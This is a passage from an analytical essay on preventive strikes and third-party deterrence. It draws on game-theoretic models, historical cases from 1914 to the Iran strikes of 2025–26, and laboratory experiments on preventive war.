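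Attackers seem to understand this. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence routed its attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was already a likely suspect because of its earlier hacking. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender can't deter its rivals one at a time. If it watches only the most dangerous ones, the others become bolder, and their attacks make it easier for the dangerous ones to hide their own.

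The model assumes that the defender would want to punish an attacker it could identify. An outside protector gains less from punishing than the victim does, so it will usually need to be surer who attacked. In the example, Iran's threshold is 75 per cent because its benefit from hitting the right target is a quarter of its loss from hitting a wrong one, before that benefit is subtracted from the loss. If a protector's benefit were only a tenth of the loss, it would need to be 90 per cent sure.

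### When better evidence makes things worse

Better detection can weaken deterrence. In the Iranian example, with the original attack rates, suppose Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look like Saudi attacks. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive, but it now leaves Iran less than 40 per cent sure that Saudi Arabia is responsible, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. This casts doubt on the evidence against Israel, so Iran stops acting on that as well. With Iran punishing no attacks, both countries attack whenever they can, and the overall probability of an attack rises from 43 to 67 per cent.

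| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks whose author is always clear | Helps |
| Detecting more attacks of every kind, with identification no worse | Helps |
| Fewer false alarms | Helps |
| Missing an attack altogether instead of failing to pin it on its author | Helps |
| Detecting more attacks whose author is hard to identify | Can backfire |
| More certainty about attacks that already lead to retaliation | Can backfire |

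The last result is that a threat to retaliate deters only some attacks when the evidence of an attack is unreliable. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that North Korea has attacked. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers follows three-quarters of attacks, but also appears a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. If the United States always retaliated after such traffic, North Korea would stop attacking and every alarm would be false. If it never retaliated, North Korea would always attack. North Korea therefore attacks a quarter of the time, the rate at which suspicious traffic makes the United States exactly 50 per cent sure of an attack.

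Now suppose American analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of attacks. Traffic without the code becomes weaker evidence of an attack, because a real attack might have revealed the code. The attack rate has to rise to 1/3 before such traffic again leaves the United States 50 per cent sure of an attack, so the United States suffers more attacks even though it knows more.

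It could avoid this by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. In a 2018 draft of *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, the same researchers show that a defender who can do so faces fewer attacks from everyone. After some kinds of evidence, the best policy is harsher than what the defender would otherwise choose. After ambiguous evidence it can be milder, because once the threat has deterred most real attacks, a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), they therefore urge the American government to retaliate hard when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't.

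Automatic sanctions therefore need a high standard of proof. The draft criticises a proposal to hold governments responsible for every cyberattack that comes from their territory. Such a rule would punish many innocent governments and reward anyone who wanted to provoke a fight between two others. When there are two possible attackers, both attack more often as one of them stands to gain more from the defender retaliating against the other.

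Baliga and colleagues also find that a defender always benefits from gaining a more destructive means of retaliation than those it has, but that gaining a less destructive one can undermine deterrence. This is a problem for outside protectors, who often prefer sanctions to force. A protector that might have used a severe response against a clear culprit may settle for a mild one if it has that option.

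### Protection that makes a state bolder

A protector's promise also affects the state it protects, even if the protector is certain to act, will arrive in time and knows whom to blame. Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, model a crisis between a *challenger*, a *protégé* and the protégé's protector. The challenger can make a demand or leave things as they are. If it makes a demand, the protégé concedes or resists. If the protégé resists, the protector decides whether to support it. If the protector does, the challenger fights or backs down. Without that support, the protégé has to give in, and may also end the alliance.

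In the numerical example, a protégé that concedes at once gets 2. If it resists a challenger that is willing to fight, it gets 4 with the protector's support, even though this means war. Without support, it gets 0 if it is loyal, meaning that it would keep the alliance even if the protector didn't help. A loyal protégé therefore resists if it thinks support is more likely than not. If the protector raises the chance of support from 0.4 to 0.6, this protégé resists instead of conceding.

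This does no harm if the promise also stops the challenger from making the demand. The challenger gets 4 from the status quo. If it makes a demand and a loyal protégé resists, it gets 1 from a war and 6 if the protector stays out. With a 0.6 chance of support, the demand is worth 3 on average, so the challenger does not make it. But if the challenger expects its position to get worse, as a declining state does, and values the status quo at only 2, it will make the demand despite the promise, and war follows with probability 0.6. With the weaker promise, the protégé would have conceded, avoiding war. So a half-firm promise is most dangerous when the challenger has a preventive motive. A promise certain to be kept would still deter this challenger, since war is worth only 1 to it.

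A protector may not be able to make such a promise believable. In the example, its payoff is 1 if it fights beside its protégé, 2 if it abandons the protégé but keeps the alliance, and 0 if the alliance breaks up. It will reliably fight only if it thinks the protégé is more likely than not to leave when abandoned. In that case, no challenger makes a demand. If the chance of the protégé leaving is 48 per cent, the protector supports it only half the time. A challenger willing to fight then makes its demand, the protégé resists 96 per cent of the time, and the chance of war is 48 per cent.

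Zagare and Kilgour call this half-support a *straddle strategy*. It may deter a challenger that is bluffing, and it gives the protégé some reason to compromise. It never deters a challenger that would rather fight than back down.

Protection can probably embolden a state more than the model implies, because the model's protégé only responds to demands, while real protégés can also start the crisis. Germany's unconditional backing in July 1914, known as the blank cheque, reduced Austria-Hungary's interest in settling its conflict with Serbia peacefully. A rising rival with a strong protector may likewise refuse the concessions that would have made a preventive strike unnecessary.

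### Britain in 1914

Zagare and Kilgour apply the model to British policy before the First World War, with Germany as the challenger, France as the protégé and Britain as the protector. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wanted to deter Germany without encouraging France and, through France, Russia. He therefore refused to promise either that Britain would fight or that it wouldn't. This had seemed to work in 1905 and 1911, when Germany clashed with France over Morocco and backed down both times.

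Deterrence failed in 1914. On 30 July Grey turned down a German offer to annex no French or Belgian territory if Britain stayed neutral. Germany invaded Belgium anyway, and on 4 August it ignored a British ultimatum to respect Belgian neutrality. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, was surprised that Britain went to war over what he called "just a scrap of paper".

Many people have blamed Grey for being vague. Sergei Sazonov, Russia's foreign minister at the time, later wrote that a clear and early statement of British solidarity with France and Russia might have prevented the war. The political scientist Glenn Snyder also thought an unequivocal warning might have done so.

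Zagare and Kilgour answer that nobody would have believed such a warning from Grey. The cabinet was deeply divided, many of the governing Liberals opposed fighting under any conditions, and until German troops entered Belgium, the public wanted to stay neutral. They think Grey's policy was sensible but could not deter Germany, because Germany had come to prefer a general war to another retreat. They quote the Kaiser's boast from early July that "this time I shall not chicken out".

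This reply to Grey's critics is persuasive about what he could credibly promise, but less so about Germany. The main evidence that Germany preferred war to retreat is that it went to war, and one could explain any failure of deterrence this way afterwards. If German leaders expected Britain to stay out, as Bethmann-Hollweg's surprise suggests, their choice doesn't show what they would have done if they had been sure Britain would fight. Zagare and Kilgour allow that Germany may even have preferred war to the situation before the crisis, and then no British policy could have deterred it.

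The model also fits Britain imperfectly. It assumes everyone knows that the protector would rather fight than lose its protégé, but Zagare and Kilgour describe Britain as barely willing to fight. France also had no obvious option of changing sides. Zagare and Kilgour replace the doubt about France's loyalty with a more general British doubt about what abandoning France would mean.

Timothy Crawford, another political scientist, instead attributes the failure to Britain's weak influence. He argues that France could rely on Russia and Germany on Austria-Hungary, so neither depended enough on British goodwill. Zagare and Kilgour doubt that these allies made the difference, since Austria added little to Germany's strength in the west and, without Britain, France was no match for Germany. They also point out that Crawford would need to show that similar policies succeeded when the parties had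 worse alternatives.

### Guarantees with conditions

A protector can also attach conditions to its help instead of leaving it to chance. According to Zagare and Kilgour, Germany meant its 1879 defensive alliance with Austria-Hungary partly to discourage a Russian challenge and partly to encourage Austria to settle its dispute with Russia over the Balkans. Within two years, all three empires had joined in the Three Emperors' League. Whether the alliance restrained Austria later depended on Germany's willingness to refuse support. In a Balkan crisis in 1913, Germany declined to support Austria and Austria gave way, but a year later Germany backed it without conditions.

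The American commitment to Taiwan follows a similar logic. The Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 is deliberately vague about when the United States would help. Zagare and Kilgour interpret this as an attempt to deter China and restrain Taiwan's government, which can't be sure of support if it provokes a conflict.

A clear condition has an advantage over vagueness. If the protector says it will defend its protégé against any unprovoked attack but not in a war the protégé starts, the protégé knows how to keep its protection and the attacker knows when it would face a response. In the model, support can then be certain when the attacker has to be deterred and absent when the protégé has to be restrained. But it is hard to judge what counts as provocation. A preventive attacker will usually say that its rival's growth provoked it, and a protector that would rather not fight has an incentive to agree.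 A condition that names observable acts, such as crossing a border or refusing an inspection, gives both of them less room to treat growth as provocation.

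## Nuclear programmes as targets: China in 1969, Iraq in 1981, Iran in 2025 and 2026

A state considering a strike can ask outside powers how they would react. Soviet officials did this in 1969, when they asked the United States and several communist parties about a possible attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union never attacked the sites. But Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025.

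Nuclear programmes are tempting targets for a preventive strike because a bomb would greatly shift the balance of power, and building one depends on a few sites. Outside powers often know about a programme for years, which gives them time to say what they would do to an attacker, but they made few specific threats in these cases.

### The first plan to strike China

American officials considered striking China's programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. China had attacked India in 1962, was threatening to invade Taiwan and was supporting North Vietnam and North Korea. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) reports that an official named Johnson compiled two studies arguing that a Chinese bomb would not change Asia's military balance much, so the United States didn't need to take military action. According to the article, these studies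 widened the debate and may have helped prevent a strike. In the comparison G > C + p × L, Johnson was arguing that G was small, which is a reason to hold back even if nobody would punish the attacker.

The United States also asked the Soviet Union about acting jointly against China's nuclear programme. Soviet help would have removed much of the risk, because the Soviet Union was the observer best able to punish an American strike. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, reports that the Soviet Union would do no more than sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

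### Soviet threats in 1969

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union were enemies. On 2 March that year, about 300 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri River. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010) argues that Mao Zedong meant to deter the Soviet Union, which had been building up its forces nearby and had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before. Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression, and a larger battle followed on 15 March.

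The Soviet Union then combined offers of talks with threats. On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao, but the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. In Mandarin radio broadcasts, the Soviet Union boasted of its nuclear missiles and mocked China for having none. Soviet officials then denied having threatened anyone. In April the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, dismissed the threats as "an empty show of strength".

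A Soviet strike became harder to dismiss as a possibility over the summer of 1969. Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities. A former deputy commander of the Soviet missile forces took over the Far Eastern military district. On 13 August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang, where China had important nuclear facilities. The Nautilus Institute's *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (2000), an American analysis, says that the Soviet Union had doubled its conventional forces near the border in three years, and that this might be preparation for a strike on China's nuclear capability or just a precaution.

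A Soviet strike on China's nuclear programme would have been preventive, although many documents from the time call it "preemptive". China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, and Soviet planners were worried about the forces it would have later.

### What Washington answered

That summer, Soviet officials asked the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy how they would react to a nuclear attack on China. They approached Americans too. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, had lunch with William Stearman, a Vietnam expert at the State Department. Davydov asked him "point blank" what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman said he couldn't predict the American response exactly, but he thought his government would view a major conflict "with considerable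 concern" and would certainly want to keep out of it.

Stearman was a mid-level official caught by surprise, but he accurately indicated to the Soviet Union that the United States would be unhappy about an attack and would probably do nothing. His answer did little to deter one.

American officials disagreed about why Davydov had asked. The State Department put the chance of an attack at well below fifty-fifty and thought he was probably just curious. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo that the "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly". In late August American intelligence noticed that the Soviet air force in the Far East had stopped flying, which can signal a coming attack. Kissinger worried that the American reaction "could figure in their calculations". He also suspected that the Soviet Union was consulting Americans to make China believe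 the United States had agreed to an attack.

A clear threat to punish the Soviet Union would have been risky. The two superpowers were about to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, American troops were fighting in Vietnam, and Kissinger thought that supporting China "would be practically to declare war on the USSR". He later wrote that the American public would not have backed a direct challenge, and that such a challenge might even have hastened a Soviet attack on China. But siding with the Soviet Union might also have encouraged it to attack. The administration therefore chose neutrality, although Kissinger wanted to lean towards China in smaller matters such as trade.

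Some officials saw advantages in a strike. In a memo summarised by Burr, William Hyland of Kissinger's staff wrote that a limited war was "by no means a disaster for the US" and might solve the problem of China's nuclear weapons. The State Department's academic consultants disagreed, expecting an attack to strengthen Mao and destabilise Asia and Europe. In the earlier models, observers fail to punish an attacker because doing so would hurt them too or because they hope someone else will. Hyland's memo suggests a simpler reason, that an observer may benefit from the attack.

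On 29 September, six weeks after the lunch, Kissinger asked Nixon to let the State Department draft guidance "deploring" reports of a planned Soviet strike. Nixon approved, but Burr could not establish whether the request reached the department.

A Chinese magazine claimed in 2010 that Kissinger had warned the Soviet ambassador of a nuclear reprisal against more than 130 Soviet cities and bases. If true, this would be the most dramatic known case of an observer deterring a preventive strike. But Gerson found no support for the claim in the available archives. The only mention of American nuclear forces he found was a recommendation to raise their alert level if the Soviet Union attacked China with nuclear weapons.

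### How a question became a threat

On 27 August the director of the CIA, Richard Helms, told reporters that the Soviet Union had been asking communist governments in Eastern Europe about an attack on China's nuclear programme. He did not mention that the Soviet Union had also asked the United States.

China began preparing for war that day. Its leaders set up a group to plan mass evacuations and the dispersal of industry, and the next day they ordered a general mobilisation in the border regions. Gerson argues that they had discounted threats made over the radio but took this one seriously because a state would be unlikely to discuss a strike with foreign governments unless it meant to carry it out. Two weeks later Zhou agreed to meet Kosygin at Beijing airport. China also dropped its demand that the Soviet Union first describe the old border treaties as "unequal", and CIA analysts concluded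 that China had "flinched".

So the observer contributed mainly by passing on the attacker's threat and making it more believable. The Soviet Union may well have wanted this. Gerson thinks one important purpose of the soundings was almost certainly to have other governments report them to China. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing the American reaction to a real plan, or both.

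If the Soviet Union was only bluffing, there was no attack to deter, so its restraint doesn't show whether observers can deter one.

### Why the Soviet Union held back

If Soviet leaders did consider a strike, their best reason to reject it was probably China's threat of a long conventional war. China's leaders relied on that threat because they doubted that their few missiles would survive an attack. Zhou told Kosygin that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China would consider itself at war and fight "to the bitter end". He also reassured Kosygin that China's nuclear capability was small and that it had its hands full at home.

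The threat was frightening because China had about 59 divisions along the border, more than the Soviet Union had, although China's were lightly armed. An invasion could have cut the Trans-Siberian Railroad and threatened cities such as Vladivostok. Some Soviet officials were so worried by the number of Chinese soldiers that they proposed laying nuclear mines along the border.

Much of what is known about the debate in Moscow comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected. He wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use large nuclear weapons to remove the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, and that a small one would leave China able to fight on. Shevchenko isn't an ideal witness. Burr notes that he sounded much more hawkish when he spoke to an American diplomat in September 1969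 than he made himself appear in his memoirs.

Gerson finds no evidence that Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear strike, but some evidence that they thought harder about a conventional one. American intelligence judged that a conventional air raid was the most attractive option, though still a poor one. The Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese nuclear weapon, China could rebuild, and the raid might start a war with no obvious end. In the terms used earlier, C was large and G was uncertain, so the strike looked unattractive even if p was close to zero.

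The Soviet threats were dangerous even without an attack, because Chinese leaders believed them but did not trust the Soviet promise to refrain. Before the airport meeting, they feared that Kosygin's plane would carry commandos. Afterwards they noticed that he had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike, and began to suspect that the talks were cover for one. Mao and other leaders left Beijing in mid-October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history.

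Fear of a Soviet attack also hurt the Soviet Union politically, because it gave China a reason to seek better relations with the United States. That autumn Nixon and Kissinger told China through Pakistan that they were withdrawing a destroyer patrol from the Taiwan Strait, and China responded by releasing two Americans whose yacht had strayed into its waters. Nixon had wanted closer relations with China before the crisis, so he wasn't punishing the Soviet Union for its threat. But two of the Soviet Union's rivals moved closer together after only a threat, and a strike might have brought them together faster.

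### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel had not sought any other country's approval, or even told the United States, which had supplied the planes. An attacker that expects its friends to object may prefer to surprise them, because ignoring a clear warning would have worse consequences for it than acting without one.

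Israel said it bombed Iraq's reactor to prevent Iraq from making nuclear weapons. It also said that the reactor would have started running within months, after which bombing it could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. RAND identifies two things that make striking first attractive: certainty that the enemy will otherwise attack, and a large advantage from acting before it does. It was very uncertain whether Iraq would ever have attacked Israel with a nuclear weapon, but the advantage of acting early was clear, because the strike would have been much harder to justify once the reactor was running.

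The Security Council responded on 19 June by unanimously adopting Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour. The Council strongly condemned the attack, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under international safeguards. It imposed no sanctions. Israel paid no compensation and didn't open its main nuclear site to inspectors.

Other penalties were mild too. The United States held back deliveries of fighter aircraft but resumed them before the end of the summer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, suspended technical assistance to Israel. Israel had itself announced the raid, and the United States could have hurt it badly by cutting off weapons, so the weakness was in observers' willingness to punish, as in the last row of the first section's table.

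Israel attacked again in 2007, destroying a reactor in Syria. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and Israel did not publicly acknowledge the strike for more than ten years. Neither side wanted a public dispute, so outsiders were under less pressure to respond than in 1981.

### Whether the raid worked

Supporters of the Osirak raid point out that Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Nobody rebuilt the reactor, so Iraq lost a possible source of plutonium for bombs.

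Critics reply that Osirak was badly suited to making plutonium in quantity, and that French technicians and IAEA inspectors would have had a good chance of noticing an attempt. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before 1981 but had no firm programme, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one. Iraq then worked secretly on enriching uranium, which doesn't require a reactor. Inspectors learned how large this effort was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

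The 1981 raid probably blocked one route to a bomb and made Iraq more determined to find another. How long it delayed Iraq depends on whether Iraq could have misused the reactor without being caught, which nobody can now test. The new programme had not produced a weapon by 1991, when war and then inspections stopped it. Without that war, Israel could easily have faced a greater danger with less warning, because the raid had led Iraq to continue the work in secret.

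### A target that may want to be attacked

Secrecy leaves a potential attacker unsure whether the target has a bomb. The attacker may also be unsure how much the target minds being attacked. Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) combine these two doubts in *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*.

In their model, a weak state decides whether to build a bomb. If it hasn't built one, it can open its sites to inspectors and avoid an attack. If the sites stay closed, a stronger state decides whether to strike based on intelligence that is right with a probability between one half and one. Any strike hits only the weapons sites and leaves the government in place.

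The weak state is either a *deterrer*, which wants above all to avoid an attack, or a *provocateur*. A provocateur that has no bomb would rather be attacked than left alone, because an attack on an innocent state would win that state support at home and abroad and bring blame on the attacker. Observers' anger usually helps to protect a target, but it gives this provocateur a reason to invite an attack.

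If a deterrer is fairly content without a bomb, it opens its sites. A refusal then reveals that the target is a provocateur, though not whether it has built a bomb. Suppose a provocateur values an undisturbed bomb at 10, an attack on its empty site at 5, being left alone without a bomb at 2, and losing a bomb to an attack at 0. The attacker loses 10 if it leaves a bomb alone, 2 if it destroys one and 4 if it attacks an empty site. It therefore prefers to strike when it thinks the chance of a bomb is above one in three. These invented payoffs give the following equilibria:

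| | Intelligence right 60% of the time | Intelligence right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Target builds a bomb | 43% | 5% |
| Attacker strikes after a report of a bomb | 100% | 86% |
| Attacker strikes after a report of no bomb | 14% | 0% |
| Overall chance of an attack | 56% | 12% |
| Chance that an attacked site is empty | 50% | 67% |

Better intelligence prevents most attacks, mainly by discouraging the target from building a bomb. But a larger share of the remaining attacks are mistakes, because bombs become so rare that most reports of one are false alarms, even though the intelligence is more accurate.

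Observers might try to prevent these mistakes by punishing them. Suppose they raise the attacker's loss from hitting an empty site from 4 to 8, so that the attacker now strikes only if it thinks a bomb is more likely than not. In the case with better intelligence, the target responds to this caution by building a bomb 10 per cent of the time instead of 5. The chance of an attack rises from 12 to 15 per cent, while the chance of an attack on an empty site barely falls, from 8.1 to 7.7 per cent. Real governments don't calculate this finely, but punishing only mistaken strikes may do less good than it seems if the target can adjust.

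The attacker can't always tell a deterrer from a provocateur. If a deterrer gains little from being left alone without a bomb, it may refuse inspections and build one. When the attacker thinks it probably faces such a deterrer, it may treat any refusal as a sign that a bomb exists. A provocateur with no bomb can then refuse inspections and be mistaken for a deterrer that has one. The attacker may strike even if its intelligence correctly reports that the site is empty. If the attacker thinks a provocateur is more likely, it becomes more cautious, which a deterrer can exploit by building a bomb.

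Jelnov and colleagues use this result to argue that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 could have been rational even if good intelligence had correctly indicated that Iraq had no such weapons. They also think Saddam's failure to cooperate fully with inspectors is consistent with him being a provocateur. The example fits their model badly, because the model's provocateur survives to enjoy the sympathy, while the invasion removed Saddam from power. They describe another possible explanation, based on a model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, that a weak state refuses inspections so that others will think it may have a bomb and leave it alone. That motive seems more plausible for a ruler whose survival was at stake.

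### Iran in June 2025

Iran said its programme was peaceful and allowed some inspections, but it continued to enrich uranium well beyond what power reactors need. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its obligations to inspectors, and Israel attacked the next day.

Israeli aircraft bombed the enrichment plant at Natanz and facilities at Isfahan, and Israel killed senior Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within a few months. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. These statements don't quite contradict each other, since Netanyahu was describing what Iran could do and the officials were describing what it was doing. A preventive attacker acts on a rival's capability and may not wait for evidence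 that the rival is building a weapon.

On 22 June American forces struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep under a mountain. President Trump said they had "completely and totally obliterated" the sites. A leaked early American intelligence assessment suggested a delay of only months, while the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Everyone agreed that the damage was heavy. The main uncertainty was what had happened to Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that just before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks, so inspectors could not check where the uranium was.

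Russia and China condemned the strikes, but neither came to Iran's defence. Russia had signed a partnership treaty with Iran that January, but the treaty did not commit it to fight for Iran. Russia, China and Pakistan proposed a Security Council resolution calling for a ceasefire, but the Council never adopted it. The United States could have vetoed any measure against itself or Israel.

The Gulf states also condemned Israel's attack, and they had reasons to fear a wider war. Iran responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and Qatar condemned that attack too. Iran's parliament backed closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil reaches the world, but Iran did not close it. A ceasefire between Israel and Iran began on 24 June.

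Later that year, the United Nations penalised Iran rather than its attackers. Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of breaking the 2015 nuclear agreement and used a procedure in that deal to restore earlier sanctions. Russia and China tried to delay this in September and failed. The sanctions were not a response to the strikes, but the attackers could see that Iran's conduct worried several important observers at least as much as the strikes did.

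Jelnov and colleagues had suggested that an attack might help Iran. They argued that if the United States had struck before the 2015 agreement and nobody had found evidence of a bomb, more countries would have supported lifting sanctions and the United States would have been reluctant to attack again. After the 2025 strikes, however, sanctions returned, and the United States was at war with Iran again in 2026. Their argument depended on Iran looking innocent, because a target can gain from outrage only if it can persuade observers that the attacker was wrong. Iran could not easily do that when it had a large stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors could no longer find.

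Governments rarely publish how they expected others to react, so it is hard to know how much Israel and the United States considered these reactions. The objections did not stop either country from striking in June. Observers had condemned the Osirak strike without imposing much of a penalty, so Israel also had little reason to expect one this time.

### Threatening third parties in 2026

In the 2026 war, Iran relied less on observers' sympathy and more on its ability to hurt them. In the opinion essay *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion*, Lieberman writes that Iran threatened vulnerable Gulf states, targeted energy infrastructure and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The essay gives no sources for these events, so it is more useful for its argument than as a record of the war.

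The argument builds on the political scientist Daniel Sobelman's idea of *triangular coercion*, in which a weak state that can't do enough damage to a strong enemy threatens others whose welfare that enemy values. Because the Gulf states are vulnerable, an attack on Iran would hurt the United States more, even if they punished no one. This raises C instead of p. If a war would do 100 units of damage to the Gulf states and the United States cared about their losses a fifth as much as its own, the threat would add 20 to C.

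Lieberman reports that some people credited this strategy with limiting escalation and helping Iran keep resisting. But the threat loses most of its value if the United States decides that a decisive victory is worth the harm to its partners. In the example, the added cost falls from 20 to 5 if the United States weighs its partners' losses at a twentieth of its own.

States that Iran threatens may press the United States to stop, as Iran would hope, or they may decide that Iran is the greater danger and help to defeat it. Threatening them is therefore riskier than it looks, especially since the Gulf states had criticised the 2025 attack on Iran.

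Iran's threat to shipping also failed to prevent the war, even if it limited the fighting. Iran had made the threat in June 2025 without acting on it, so its enemies may have doubted that it would act the next time. It carried out the threat in 2026 only after the attack it was supposed to deter had begun, though doing so may make the threat more believable in future.

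## Laboratory experiments on first strikes and outside punishment

It is hard to tell from the nuclear cases why a government struck or held back, because researchers cannot repeat the events of 1969 with a different balance of power. In a laboratory, they can change one condition at a time and count how many people attack. They pay subjects according to their choices, so a bad decision costs a subject a little money.

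### Attacking before the odds change

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, turned the two-period model into a game and had 470 students in Nanjing play it. In each of two stages, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight cancels every offer made so far, costs each player 5 tokens and gives all 20 tokens to the winner of a lottery. The declining player wins with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. The students played 20 rounds, usually with a new partner and a randomly chosen role each time.

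On average, an early fight is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. A fight in the second stage is worth only 1 token, so a declining player who has already accepted 10 tokens has no financial reason to fight over the rest, and a selfish rising player will keep them. This makes peace worth at most 10 tokens, so the theory predicts that the declining player always attacks in the first stage.

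In fact, declining players attacked early in 56.6 per cent of rounds. The table compares this with six variations on the game.

| Version | Students | Value of an early attack | Prediction | Attacked early | Attacked early after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 80 | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Declining player wins 70% of early fights | 80 | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
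| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 40 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 40 | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | 70 | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | – |
| Players can chat first | 80 | 11 | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Same partner and roles for 20 rounds | 80 | 11 | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |

The theory correctly predicts which changes make attacks more common, but it predicts a sudden switch from peace to war when the value of an early attack reaches 10 tokens, and the actual increase is gradual. In the first four rows, as that value rises from 7 to 9, 11 and 15 tokens, the rate of early attacks rises from 27 to 41, 57 and 72 per cent.

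Expected punishment also lowers the value of an attack, so observers might prevent some attacks with a penalty too small to deter a perfectly rational attacker. They would probably need a penalty well above the level at which attacking stops being worthwhile to prevent nearly all attacks. This extrapolates from the experiment, where the cost of fighting was certain and fell on both players, whereas punishment is uncertain and falls on the attacker.

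Ideas of fairness also affected the results. An offer of 10 tokens followed by nothing splits the 20 equally, and many students accepted it although fighting was worth slightly more on average. Some may also have disliked the one-in-five chance of losing 5 tokens. When fighting cost 9 tokens, an offer of 7 should have been enough to prevent an attack, but declining players often rejected offers below 10. Rising players learned to offer all 10, and early attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds.

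### What promises and talk achieved

Making the second offer binding removes the commitment problem, so it should have prevented all early attacks, but it reduced them by only about 12 percentage points. One reason is that rising players offered less than the needed total of 11 tokens in 42 per cent of cases. But even when the total was 11 or more, declining players attacked in 32 per cent of cases.

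Being able to make a binding offer did not raise rising players' earnings, which averaged 3.6 tokens a round, compared with 3.7 in the basic game. Declining players' average earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. A rising rival may therefore want an outside guarantee of its promises less than the theory implies, because much of the benefit can go to the side that was threatening to attack.

Two minutes of free chat nearly halved the rate of early attacks, though nothing the players said was binding. Many pairs settled on 5 tokens each in both stages, which required the declining player to trust the rising player, who could keep everything in the second stage. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 tokens 66 per cent of the time in the basic game and 31 per cent of the time after a chat. In every version without binding offers, the rising player also announced a plan for the second stage,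 but Abbink and colleagues found that these announcements had no measurable effect on attacks.

Playing with the same partner also reduced attacks, but an early attack in one round made another within the same pair about 37 percentage points more likely in the next round.

### When a longer future makes war more likely

Repetition had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) tested Fearon's model with 72 students, who divided a resource worth $1 in each period. The rising player's chance of winning a fight was 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner received the whole resource for the rest of the game.

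The game continued after each period with probability 0.7 for half the students and 0.3 for the other half. Fearon's condition for war is met only in the longer game, where 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.19 exceeds 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. In the shorter game, an offer of 73 cents in the first period should be enough to prevent war.

The students played against a series of partners, then repeated the whole series. In the first series, the declining players attacked in the first period 54 per cent of the time in the longer game and 55 per cent in the shorter. In the second, the rates were 63 and 51 per cent, a difference that chance could fairly easily explain. Much of the fighting in the shorter game followed poor offers, which averaged 63 cents even in the second series. The gap was much clearer after offers of 70 cents or more, when the declining players attacked 61 per cent of the time in the longer game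 and 35 per cent in the shorter.

Repetition had different effects in the two experiments because they repeated different things. In the Nanjing experiment, each new round restored the original balance of power, so a declining player could punish a stingy partner and hope for better treatment next time. In Tingley's game, a longer future meant more periods with a rival who would stay strong. A dominant agent deciding whether to destroy a rising rival is in a position closer to Tingley's game, because it won't regain a lost lead.

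### Fear without anything to gain

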